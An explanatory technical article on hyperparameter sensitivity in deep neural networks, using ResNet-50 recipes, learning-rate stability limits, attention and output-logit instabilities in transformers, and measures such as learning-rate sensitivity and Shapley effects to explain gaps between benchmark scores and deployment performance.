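# Hyperparameter sensitivity of deep neural networks and the gap between benchmark accuracy and deployment performance

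## What are hyperparameters, and how does a benchmark score depend on them?

A hyperparameter is a machine-learning setting that people choose and that is not learned during training, such as the size of each training step or the number of layers in the model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines hyperparameters as "configuration variables controlling the behavior of machine learning algorithms". *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the word more loosely, for anything a person can control to affect learning. Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much a model's performance changes when these settings vary within a stated range. For deep neural networks the change can be large, so a published accuracy figure describes a network with one particular set of hyperparameters.

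*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced the image classifier ResNet-50. It is a convenient example because people have since retrained it with very different settings.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has about 25.6 million of them. It takes in the pixels of an image, usually 224 by 224, passes them through 50 layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for each of 1,000 categories. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The categories and images come from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that includes 1.28 million for training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring category is correct.

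A new network starts with random weights and guesses at chance. Training improves it by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For one image the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct category: zero when *p* is 1, and larger without limit as *p* falls toward 0. The gradient *g* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight *w* a little the other way:

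*w* ← *w* − *η g*

The factor *η* is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over all 1.28 million images for every small step would take far too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of images at each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Ninety epochs with 256 images per batch come to about 450,000 steps.

### Two kinds of hyperparameter

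Architecture hyperparameters set the form of the network's formula, including its depth (the number of layers), its width (how many numbers each layer passes on), and the type of normalization that rescales signals between layers. Training hyperparameters control how the formula's weights get their values.

The effect of a network's depth can depend on other architectural choices. Kaiming He and colleagues first trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one did worse, with 28.54% error against 27.94%. They then added shortcut connections, which add the input of each small group of layers to its output, so that the group only has to learn a correction. With these connections, the deeper network did better, with 25.03% error against 27.88%.

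Among the training hyperparameters, the learning rate usually gets the most attention. If it is too small, training is slow; if it is too large, the loss can fluctuate or grow instead of falling. The batch size sets how many images contribute to each gradient. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which permits a higher learning rate, and a common rule of thumb sets the rate to 0.1 × *b*/256 for a batch of *b* images. The rule is only approximate. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tong He, Zhi Zhang and colleagues (2018) went from 256 to 1,024 images per batch using this rule alone. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.87% to 75.17%, and they needed further adjustments to recover it.

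Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each step to keep the network from fitting quirks of the training images. In plain SGD the update becomes *w* ← *w* − *η*(*g* + *λw*), where *λ* is the strength of the pull. Initialization is the rule for drawing the random starting weights. Tong He and colleagues drew them uniformly from the range −*a* to *a*, with *a* = √(6/(*d*<sub>in</sub> + *d*<sub>out</sub>)), where the two *d*'s count a layer's inputs and outputs, so wider layers start with smaller weights. The schedule changes the learning rate during training. A step schedule might divide it by 10 every 30 epochs, while a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly to zero, equaling ½(1 + cos(*πt*/*T*))*η* at step *t* of *T*. Many schedules also begin with a warmup, a short period at a low rate while the weights are still close to random.

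The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the images. It is an unusual hyperparameter because nobody expects one value to be reliably better than another, but it still affects the score. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds and otherwise identical settings. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points.

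That spread helps us judge whether a change in a hyperparameter affected accuracy. Using the same recipe and a single seed, Wightman and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002, and accuracy dropped from 79.85% to 78.24%, far more than chance could explain. Raising the weight decay from 0.02 to 0.03 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, which might be due to chance.

### The tuning loop

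No formula gives the best settings in advance, so people find them by trial. They divide the data into three parts, using training data to set the weights, validation data to compare configurations, and test data to get the figure they report. Nobody should use the test data until the choices are final. To search for good settings, people pick a configuration, train the network, measure it on the validation data, then change something and train again. They keep the configuration with the best validation result.

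In a small, typical example of hyperparameter tuning, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight learning rates for ResNet-50, from 0.001 to 1.0, and settled on 0.1, the value Kaiming He's group had used in 2015.

Testing every combination of six hyperparameters with five values each would take 15,625 runs, and a single run of the longest recipe of Wightman and colleagues takes 110 hours on four graphics processors, so nobody tries every combination. *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) is unusually open about how engineers at PyTorch, a widely used software library, searched instead. They combined grid search with a greedy approach, fixing a good value for one setting before moving on to the next. They explored with runs of roughly 200 epochs, moved to 400 as they narrowed the options, and finished at 600. ResNet-50's accuracy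 rose from 76.130% to 80.858%. Longer training brought the largest single gain, 1.8 points, but they warn that this number is misleading because the gain depended on earlier changes to the learning rate and training images. Training the old baseline for longer would have brought much less. Most of the intermediate figures are also the best of three runs, not the average.

Choosing hyperparameters by their validation scores is a mild form of fitting to the validation images, which is why separate test data is needed. Someone who tries 200 configurations and keeps the best has partly selected for luck on those particular images. ImageNet has 100,000 test images, with predictions scored by a server, but the well-known ResNet-50 figures are accuracies on its 50,000 validation images, the same images that guide the tuning. Careful researchers try to limit this effect. The PyTorch engineers chose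 one setting on half of the validation images and confirmed it on the other half. Wightman and colleagues searched only a coarse grid and evaluated each model at the end of its run instead of at its best point. Even so, the reference run for their 300-epoch recipe scored 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds.

A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, normally shows one number beside each model's name. It seldom includes the tuning budget, meaning how many configurations somebody tried or how much computing time they used. The same network's score also depends on the scoring rule. For ImageNet, the common rule is to shrink the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224 square, and count the network's top category as right or wrong. Later papers quote 75.3% accuracy for the original ResNet-50 under this kind of rule. Kaiming He and colleagues,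 who introduced the network, reported results equivalent to 77.15% accuracy (22.85% error) when they averaged the outputs over ten crops of each image, and 79.26% (20.74% error) when they averaged over several image sizes.

### Recipe or architecture?

A recipe is a full set of training hyperparameters. The history of ResNet-50 lets us separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, at least roughly.

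In 2018 Tong He and colleagues raised the network's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29%, though not all of the gain came from training. Their baseline was already at 75.87% because it was a slightly different implementation. Better settings for large batches and lower numerical precision raised it to 76.21%. Three minor changes to the architecture, mostly to how the network shrinks the image, raised it to 77.16%. The remaining 2.13 points came from training: a cosine schedule; label smoothing, which sets the training targets slightly below full certainty; mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels; and distillation, in which the network is also trained to match a larger one's outputs. Architecture accounts for about one point of the four, so it isn't strictly true that the same network went from 75.3% to 79.29%.

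Wightman and colleagues removed this complication in 2021 by leaving the architecture alone, and reached 80.4%. The two ends of the story look like this:

| | Original recipe | Longest recipe of Wightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 600 |
| Batch size | 256 | 2,048 |
| Update rule | SGD with momentum | LAMB |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Schedule | divide by 10 every 30 epochs | cosine, with warmup |
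| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Blending of training images | none | mixup and CutMix |
| Top-1 accuracy | 75.3% | 80.4% |

(LAMB is a variant of gradient descent for large batches, and its learning rates do not compare directly with those of SGD. CutMix pastes a piece of one training image into another.)

The 2021 network differs slightly from the original ResNet-50 because it is the PyTorch version, which moves one downsampling step inside some blocks to a later layer. Tong He's group had found that this change adds roughly half a point of accuracy. The better baseline is therefore the 76.1% that PyTorch's older weights score on this version, which puts the gain from the recipe alone at a little over four points. PyTorch now offers two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50, which score 76.130% and 80.858%. *Revisiting ResNets* found similar proportions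 for another network in the family, with better training alone raising accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% and two small changes to the architecture adding 1.2 points.

Differences of this size can decide which architecture looks better. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and tuned a 300-epoch training recipe for each. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the recipe tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%. Training both networks the same way therefore favors whichever one the recipe suits better.

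These ResNet-50 figures are out of date. ImageNet remains the most widely used benchmark for this kind of network, according to *ViT-5* (2026), which reports 86.0% for a newer and larger design. The older numbers serve here only to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, which is still a problem. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) tests a new update rule on ResNet-50 and reports 78.05% after 100 epochs, against 77.42% for the baseline. This is a reasonable comparison of update rules because both runs share a recipe, but the baseline score is three points below what ResNet-50 can achieve. Wightman's group had already reached 78.1% in 100 epochs five years earlier.

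### Training settings, serving settings and data

Training settings affect a network's score by changing its weights. Serving settings are choices made when running a finished network, such as its numerical precision or the resolution of its input images, and they can change the score while the weights stay the same. When PyTorch's engineers resized test images to 232 pixels instead of 256 before cropping, accuracy rose by 0.224 points with no further training. Hugging Face's October 2024 post *Trick or ResNet Treat* shows that serving settings can also change how two models rank. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights beat those from the longest recipe of Wightman and colleagues at 224 pixels, 80.856% to 80.368%, but lose at 288 pixels, 80.87% to 81.232%.

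Performance can also change because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The new data may come from different cameras, hospitals or users. The network that Wightman and colleagues trained to 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet scored 68.7% on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images for the same categories. The deployment gap is the difference between a model's benchmark performance and its performance in use, and it can come from shifted data, changed serving settings, or both.

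## Why does the same network train well under one setting and fail under another?

Often the reason is the learning rate, and a loss with a single weight is enough to show how. Take *f*(*w*) = ½*λw*², a parabola with its minimum at *w* = 0. Here *λ* stands for the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as *w* moves, and no longer for the strength of weight decay. The gradient is *λw*, so one step of gradient descent gives

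*w* ← *w* − *ηλw* = (1 − *ηλ*)*w*

Each step multiplies *w* by the same factor, so after *t* steps *w* is (1 − *ηλ*)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value. It approaches the minimum only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that the learning rate *η* must stay below 2/*λ*. With *λ* = 10 the limit is 0.2:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Size of *w* after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5% of its start |
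| 0.1 | 0 | 0, after a single step |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.5% of its start |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 times its start |

Training succeeds at a learning rate of 0.19 but fails at 0.21, which is about a tenth higher. Lowering the rate from 0.19 to 0.01, a factor of 19, leaves performance exactly the same.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. A quadratic loss splits into separate one-weight problems along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures of those problems. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, sets the learning-rate limit for the whole network. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, both directions converge. At 0.11,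 the distance from the minimum along the steep direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the run diverges even though the distance along the other direction is still shrinking.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a real network changes a great deal during training, so people can't measure it once and set the learning rate just below the limit. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the training data at every step, and found that the sharpness tends to rise as long as it is below 2/*η*. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate of 0.01 would be about one-thirtieth of the limit at the start of that run and 11 times the limit at the peak.

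They then looked at what happens when the sharpness reaches the limit, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. Once a small network passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, just as in the quadratic example. After about 215 steps the loss jumped. It then came back down, whereas a quadratic loss would have kept growing. The network's loss continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or slightly above 2/*η*, a regime called the edge of stability. When the group cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit. The learning rate therefore affects which part of the loss surface the network reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

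A model with two quantities explains the recovery. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, take it from earlier work and write it as

*x* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*x*

*λ* ← *λ* + *η*(*α* − *βx*²)

Here *x* is the displacement along the steepest direction, *λ* is the sharpness, *α* is the rate at which the sharpness drifts on its own, and *β* is a positive constant. While *x* is small and *α* is positive, the sharpness rises. When *ηλ* exceeds 2, where *η* is the learning rate, *x* starts to grow. Once *x*² is larger than *α*/*β*, the sharpness falls, and when *ηλ* is below 2 again, *x* shrinks. If the learning rate is much too high, the sharpness cannot fall fast enough and the run diverges. Instability therefore begins at a learning rate of 2/*λ*, but there is a second, higher threshold from which training does not recover.

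A low enough learning rate keeps training below the edge but slows it. In one comparison by Cohen's group, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one. However, sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the usual classification loss it tends to drop near the end of training.

### What warmup does

Kalra and Barkeshli tested warmup, the gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, on several kinds of network and concluded that it helps mainly by allowing a higher peak rate. Many networks start out in a sharp region, but their sharpness falls by itself early in training, and warmup gives it time to fall before the rate gets high. If the rate still reaches the limit for stable training, a brief instability pushes the sharpness down further. Networks with very small initial outputs start in a flat region and become sharper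 from the beginning, so they gain less from warmup.

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a reason for the early fall. They prove for several simple architectures that the curvature is at most

*H*<sub>0</sub> + *H*<sub>1</sub>(*f* − *f*\*)

where *f* is the current loss, *f*\* is the lowest possible loss, and the two *H*'s are constants. As the loss falls, so does this ceiling, and the safe learning rate goes up. On language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters they found a roughly linear relation between curvature and loss for much of early training. In a 70-million-parameter model, the falling phase covered about 20% of the total reduction in loss, after which the sharpness began to rise. These runs used SGD, though, and most language models train with Adam, to which the limit of 2/*λ* does not directly apply.

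### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

The stability limit on sharpness, 2/*η*, is exact for full-batch gradient descent on a quadratic. Momentum, which adds a fraction *β* of the previous step to the new one, raises it to (2 + 2*β*)/*η*, or 3.8/*η* for the common choice of *β* = 0.9.

Each minibatch has its own loss surface, so Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured "batch sharpness", the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. In their small image classifiers, batch sharpness settled at 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. The ordinary sharpness settled lower, and smaller batches reduced it further. A maximum learning rate calculated from the ordinary sharpness would therefore be too high.

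Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida provided independent support in October 2026. In *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, they assumed that training ends at the edge of stability and derived a formula for how the final loss changes with the learning rate. For small batches, the formula matched the measured slopes when they used batch sharpness but not when they used ordinary sharpness.

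Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with large gradients take relatively small steps. What counts is then the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after this rescaling. Its limit is

(2 + 2*β*<sub>1</sub>) / ((1 − *β*<sub>1</sub>)*η*)

where *β*<sub>1</sub> is Adam's momentum setting. For *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 this comes to 38/*η*, and *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that full-batch Adam does settle there. The ordinary sharpness can go on rising in the meantime, which *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests as one reason why Adam is comparatively forgiving.

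### Signals that grow or vanish with depth

Some failures depend on the network's architecture as well as the learning rate. The oldest comes from multiplying many matrices. If a layer has *d* inputs and random weights with mean zero and variance *s*², it multiplies the variance of its inputs by about *ds*², and *L* such layers multiply it by about (*ds*²)<sup>*L*</sup>. Over 50 layers, a typical signal falls to 0.5% of its original size if each layer shrinks it by a tenth, and grows 117-fold if each enlarges it by a tenth. Gradients travel back through the same matrices, so those reaching the early layers are either tiny or huge.

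A good initialization keeps *ds*² close to 1. The rule in the previous section does this because numbers drawn uniformly between −*a* and *a* have variance *a*²/3, which equals 1/*d* for a layer with *d* inputs and *d* outputs. Layers followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, need twice that variance because ReLU removes half of the signal's mean square. Shortcut connections and normalization layers make networks less sensitive to initialization.

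In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, attention can also make training unstable. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, without its normalization layers. The run diverged after the numbers inside the attention layers grew much faster than the signal passing from layer to layer.

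### Attention logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, every token has a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, each computed by multiplying the token's current representation by a weight matrix. The attention logit between tokens *i* and *j* is

*z<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d<sub>h</sub>*

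where *d<sub>h</sub>* is the length of the vectors. A softmax turns the logits for token *i* into weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

Attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three logits become ten times larger, the first token gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the layer effectively copies that token's value. The softmax is also almost flat there, so the gradients that could undo this are tiny.

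Attention logits can grow quickly because they depend on the product of queries and keys. If the query and key weights both double, the logits quadruple. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, add that the larger the queries, the more a given change in the keys moves the logits, and vice versa. A learning rate that was harmless early on can therefore cause large jumps in the logits later. *MERIT* (2025) reports the same surge in GPT models trained with very large batches, which call for higher learning rates. It found that the attention weights ended up concentrated on single tokens.

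Query-key normalization breaks the link between the size of the weights and the size of the logits:

1. The layer computes the query and key as usual.
2. It divides each vector by its root mean square, so that its length becomes √*d<sub>h</sub>*. (One version subtracts the mean first.)
3. It multiplies each component by a learned number called a gain.
4. It takes the dot product and divides by √*d<sub>h</sub>*.

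With all gains at 1, the dot product cannot exceed *d<sub>h</sub>*, so no logit can exceed √*d<sub>h</sub>*, which is 8 for 64-dimensional vectors. Doubling the query weights no longer changes the logits, because step 2 cancels the doubling.

Ishikawa and colleagues point out that if rescaling a set of weights leaves the loss unchanged, doubling those weights divides their curvature by four. Larger weights can thus reduce the sharpness to suit a high learning rate without changing the network's output. They also prove that, under certain idealized conditions, the final loss does not depend on the learning rate.

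Logits can still grow through the gains. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest logit rose slowly this way before it leveled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables, had a more serious version of this problem because it also had a learned scale on the logits, and the gains and the scale could compound each other's growth. Its developers removed the gains and applied weight decay to the scale.

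### Output logits and the z-loss

A language model's last layer produces one logit *y<sub>i</sub>* for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is *e<sup>y<sub>i</sub></sup>*/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *e<sup>y<sub>j</sub></sup>* over all tokens *j*. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't stop the logits from all drifting up or down by the same amount.

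The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The token with the higher logit should get a probability of 14.2%, but it gets 9.1% if 128.5 is rounded to 128. This rounding does occur in the 16-bit format common in training, where neighboring numbers just above 128 are a whole unit apart.

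Google researchers proposed the z-loss after they ran into the problem while training their PaLM model. It adds a small penalty, usually 0.0001 × (log *Z*)², to the ordinary loss. If every logit shifts by *a*, log *Z* also shifts by *a*, so the penalty can correct a drift that leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) derives the penalty's gradient, which in this version is 0.0002 × log *Z* × *p<sub>i</sub>* for the logit of a token with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. When the logits have drifted down, log *Z* is negative, and gradient descent pushes them back up, most strongly for the most likely tokens. The gradient is zero at *Z* = 1, where each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability.

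### The experiments of Wortsman and colleagues

Researchers first noticed these two problems in very large models, where a failed run is too expensive to repeat for study. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They trained language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and a few larger ones, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They used AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps. For each set of seven runs, they calculated the learning-rate sensitivity, which is how far the final loss was above the best loss in the set, on average.

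Without query-key normalization, larger models began to diverge at lower learning rates. With it, even the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3. Normalization widened the range of usable learning rates, but sensitivity still rose with model size. The researchers traced the growth of the attention logits to longer queries and keys rather than closer alignment between them. The logits also grew when the researchers replaced the softmax with a different function, so the softmax alone cannot be the cause.

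Late in training, the output logits drifted in models of every size that were trained without weight decay. Adding the z-loss fixed this, and in the larger models weight decay alone was enough.

Longer warmup lowered the sensitivity, especially in the larger models, which were unstable at 0.3 without it. Changing how weight decay works also helped. Writing *u* for Adam's update and *c* for the strength of the decay, and leaving out the schedule, the two versions are

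usual: *w* ← *w* − *η*(*u* + *cw*)

independent: *w* ← *w* − *ηu* − *cw*

In the usual version of weight decay, a higher learning rate also means stronger decay. The group used *c* = 0.1 for the usual version and 0.0001 for the independent one. At a learning rate of 0.001, both remove the same share of each weight per step, but at 0.3 the usual version removes 3% per step, 300 times as much as the independent version. Testing several learning rates with the usual version therefore also tests several strengths of weight decay, which helps explain why independent decay gave lower sensitivity.

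Making the models deeper raised sensitivity faster than making them wider. But at the largest size tested, extra depth gave a lower loss than extra width, and increasing both together gave the lowest. The maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting settings to a network's width, kept the best learning rate steady but did not reduce sensitivity.

Every run in the study whose largest attention logit went above about 10,000 had diverged. The group used the trend across smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this level at a learning rate of 0.01 without query-key normalization. The model did diverge when they trained it with those settings.

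They also found a less familiar problem, in which a default setting that is harmless in a small model can hold back a large one. Adam adds a tiny constant, 10<sup>−8</sup> by default, to the number it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, the gradients had become about that small, so the constant was shrinking the updates. Lowering it to 10<sup>−15</sup> improved the loss, while raising it to 10<sup>−6</sup> made training diverge.

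### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the findings on attention. Anson and Aitchison trained models with about a billion parameters at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03, using the newer optimizer Muon. At the lowest rate, all the methods they compared for stabilizing training did about equally well. At the highest, query-key normalization kept training stable, and so did lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights. QK clip, which shrinks those weights whenever an attention logit passes a threshold, did not keep it stable. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about problems that appear late in training.

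The failure also occurs in image models and at learning rates that aren't extreme. In *QUEST* (2026), an image transformer with standard attention crashed at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.002. At those rates, a version that normalized only one side of the query-key product reached 67.9% and 67.0% accuracy on ImageNet after 50 epochs. Weight decay also affects how query and key weights change during training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained with weight decay, and its query and key weights grew while the learning rate rose and shrank while it fell. Without weight decay, the weights grew under the same schedule.

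The z-loss has held up less well. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same seven learning rates and with models of 16 million to 221 million parameters. With the z-loss, some runs at high rates still diverged, and they note that a close look at the 2023 results shows this too. They trace the drift to Adam, which tends to shift all the output embeddings (the vectors that produce the output logits) in a common direction. Their remedy subtracts the average embedding from each one after every step. An alternative, soft-capping, squeezes each logit into a fixed range. The learning-rate sensitivities, where lower is better, were:

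| Method | 16M parameters | 57M | 221M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306 | 0.508 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.102 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Centering | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

Whether a particular run diverges is partly chance, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little. The advantage of both over the z-loss is more convincing because it appeared at every size. Output drift can also look different from one run to another. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), it can cause both slow divergence and sudden spikes from which the loss recovers.

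### A fractal boundary

The border between settings that work and settings that fail can be more intricate than the single threshold described so far. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped it for a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. He gave the two layers separate learning rates, trained the network at every point on a fine grid of the two rates, and colored each point by whether training converged. As he zoomed in on the border, doubling the magnification about 50 times, new detail kept appearing. This happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with minibatches.

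The fractal dimension of a border describes how much finer detail appears on zooming in. It is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for one so intricate that it fills an area. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment on a small transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained with Adam to predict characters in Shakespeare. The experiment used one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. The stable region had a chaotic border with dimensions between 1.54 and 1.98.

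This result is weaker than it looks. A run counted as converged only if its recent losses met fixed cutoffs for their average, their variance and their improvement since the start. Tiny differences can put runs near a cutoff on either side of it, and random speckle would also have a dimension close to 2, so some of the border may come from the cutoffs rather than from actual divergence. The result also comes from a very small transformer.

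Even a simple function can produce a fractal border. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on *x*² plus a small ripple, *ε* cos(2π*x*/*ℓ*), where *ε* is the ripple's height and *ℓ* its wavelength. The curvature of *x*² is 2, so without the ripple there is one border, at a learning rate of 2/2 = 1. With a strong enough ripple there were many borders, including many below 1, and Liu found more of them as the tested rates were spaced more finely. The change came at about *ε*/*ℓ*² = 1/(2π²), where the ripple first makes the curve bend downward in places. A slightly different learning rate takes gradient descent to a slightly different point, where the ripple's slope may be very different, so the two runs separate from there.

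Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved exactly which learning rate stops training from converging on the loss ½(*uv* − *y*)², where two weights have to multiply to a target *y*. For *y* = 1 and a start at *u* = *v* = 2, it is 2/3, and at that rate gradient descent jumps between (2, 2) and (−2, −2) forever. The sharpness at the starting point is 11, so the quadratic rule would have given a limit of only 2/11, or about 0.18. The rule is too strict here because the first step can land where the loss is much flatter. Close to the true limit, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can lead training to a completely different solution. The boundary between starting weights that converge and those that don't is smooth for this loss, but it becomes fractal when a penalty on large weights is added.

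The fine structure of the border matters little to most people who train networks. They usually try learning rates that differ by a factor of two or three, which is far too coarse to reveal it, and Liu also doubts that very narrow borders pose much risk in practice. Within the range where training works, the loss changes smoothly enough with the learning rate for Ishikawa and colleagues to predict its slope. However, Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability. This makes it hard to tune hyperparameters automatically by following the slope of the final loss, because the search moves toward the region where that slope is least reliable. A person can choose a somewhat lower rate and usually lose little. The greater danger is that the border moves. In the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues without query-key normalization, it moved to lower learning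 rates as the models grew, so a rate that was safe for a small model could make a larger one diverge.

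## How is hyperparameter sensitivity measured, and which hyperparameters matter most?

The learning rate is the most influential hyperparameter in many studies, but there are clear exceptions, and the ranking depends partly on how researchers measure influence. Some measures describe a single hyperparameter, others describe a whole search, and one describes how much the best settings change from task to task.

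### Learning-rate sensitivity

To calculate the learning-rate sensitivity of their transformers, Wortsman and colleagues averaged, over a range of learning rates *η*, the quantity

min(*ℓ*(*η*), *ℓ*<sub>0</sub>) − *ℓ*\*

where *ℓ*(*η*) is the final validation loss at that rate, *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is the loss before training, and *ℓ*\* is the best loss anywhere in the range. The minimum caps the loss of a failed run at that of an untrained network. Without the cap, one run whose loss went to infinity would make the average infinite too.

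Take two invented language models with a loss of 10.4 before training, which is about what a model gets by giving equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens:

| Learning rate | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | diverges | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | diverges | 3.4 |

Both models have a best loss of 3.0, so they would look equal in a table of best results. A's losses are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 7.4 and 7.4 above 3.0, an average of 2.24. B's losses average 0.16 above 3.0.

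The two divergent runs account for 14.8 of A's total excess of 15.7. So when some runs fail, learning-rate sensitivity mostly reflects how many fail. If we drop the two highest learning rates, the sensitivities become 0.18 and 0.10, and the models look much alike. The measure also doesn't account for how good the best loss is, so a network with a loss of 6.0 at every learning rate would have a sensitivity of zero.

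Sensitivity is harder to compare when a change to the training method alters the effect of a given learning rate. With the usual form of weight decay, the best learning rates were sometimes lower, so Wortsman and colleagues calculated sensitivity over two ranges, 0.0001 to 0.1 and 0.0003 to 0.3, and reported the smaller figure. They also point out that high sensitivity matters little in practice if the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows.

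### Sweeps, variance shares and Shapley effects

The simplest way to compare several hyperparameters is to change one at a time and keep the others at a baseline. Six hyperparameters with five values each then take 25 runs, instead of the 15,625 needed to test every combination. But the result depends on the baseline, because hyperparameters interact.

Suppose a network has two settings, each either low or high, and reaches 80% accuracy when they match and 60% when they differ. If both start low, raising either one lowers accuracy by 20 points, so both seem best left alone. If one starts low and the other high, changing either one raises accuracy by 20 points. Neither sweep shows that accuracy depends only on whether the settings match.

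A variance share uses all the combinations. If *Y* is the score and *S* is a group of hyperparameters, the group's share is

*v*(*S*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) / Var(*Y*)

To compute the share for *S*, we average the score over all the other hyperparameters for each choice of values in *S*, take the variance of those averages, and divide it by the total variance. In the example, accuracy averages 70% whether the first setting is low or high, so its share is zero. The second setting's share is also zero, but the two together have a share of 100%. The shares of single hyperparameters can therefore miss an effect that comes entirely from an interaction.

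Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide such joint effects among the hyperparameters. To compute them, we add the hyperparameters to the group one by one, record how much each raises *v*, and average over every possible order. In the example, whichever hyperparameter comes first adds nothing and the other adds 100%, so each has a Shapley effect of 50%. The effects always sum to 100%.

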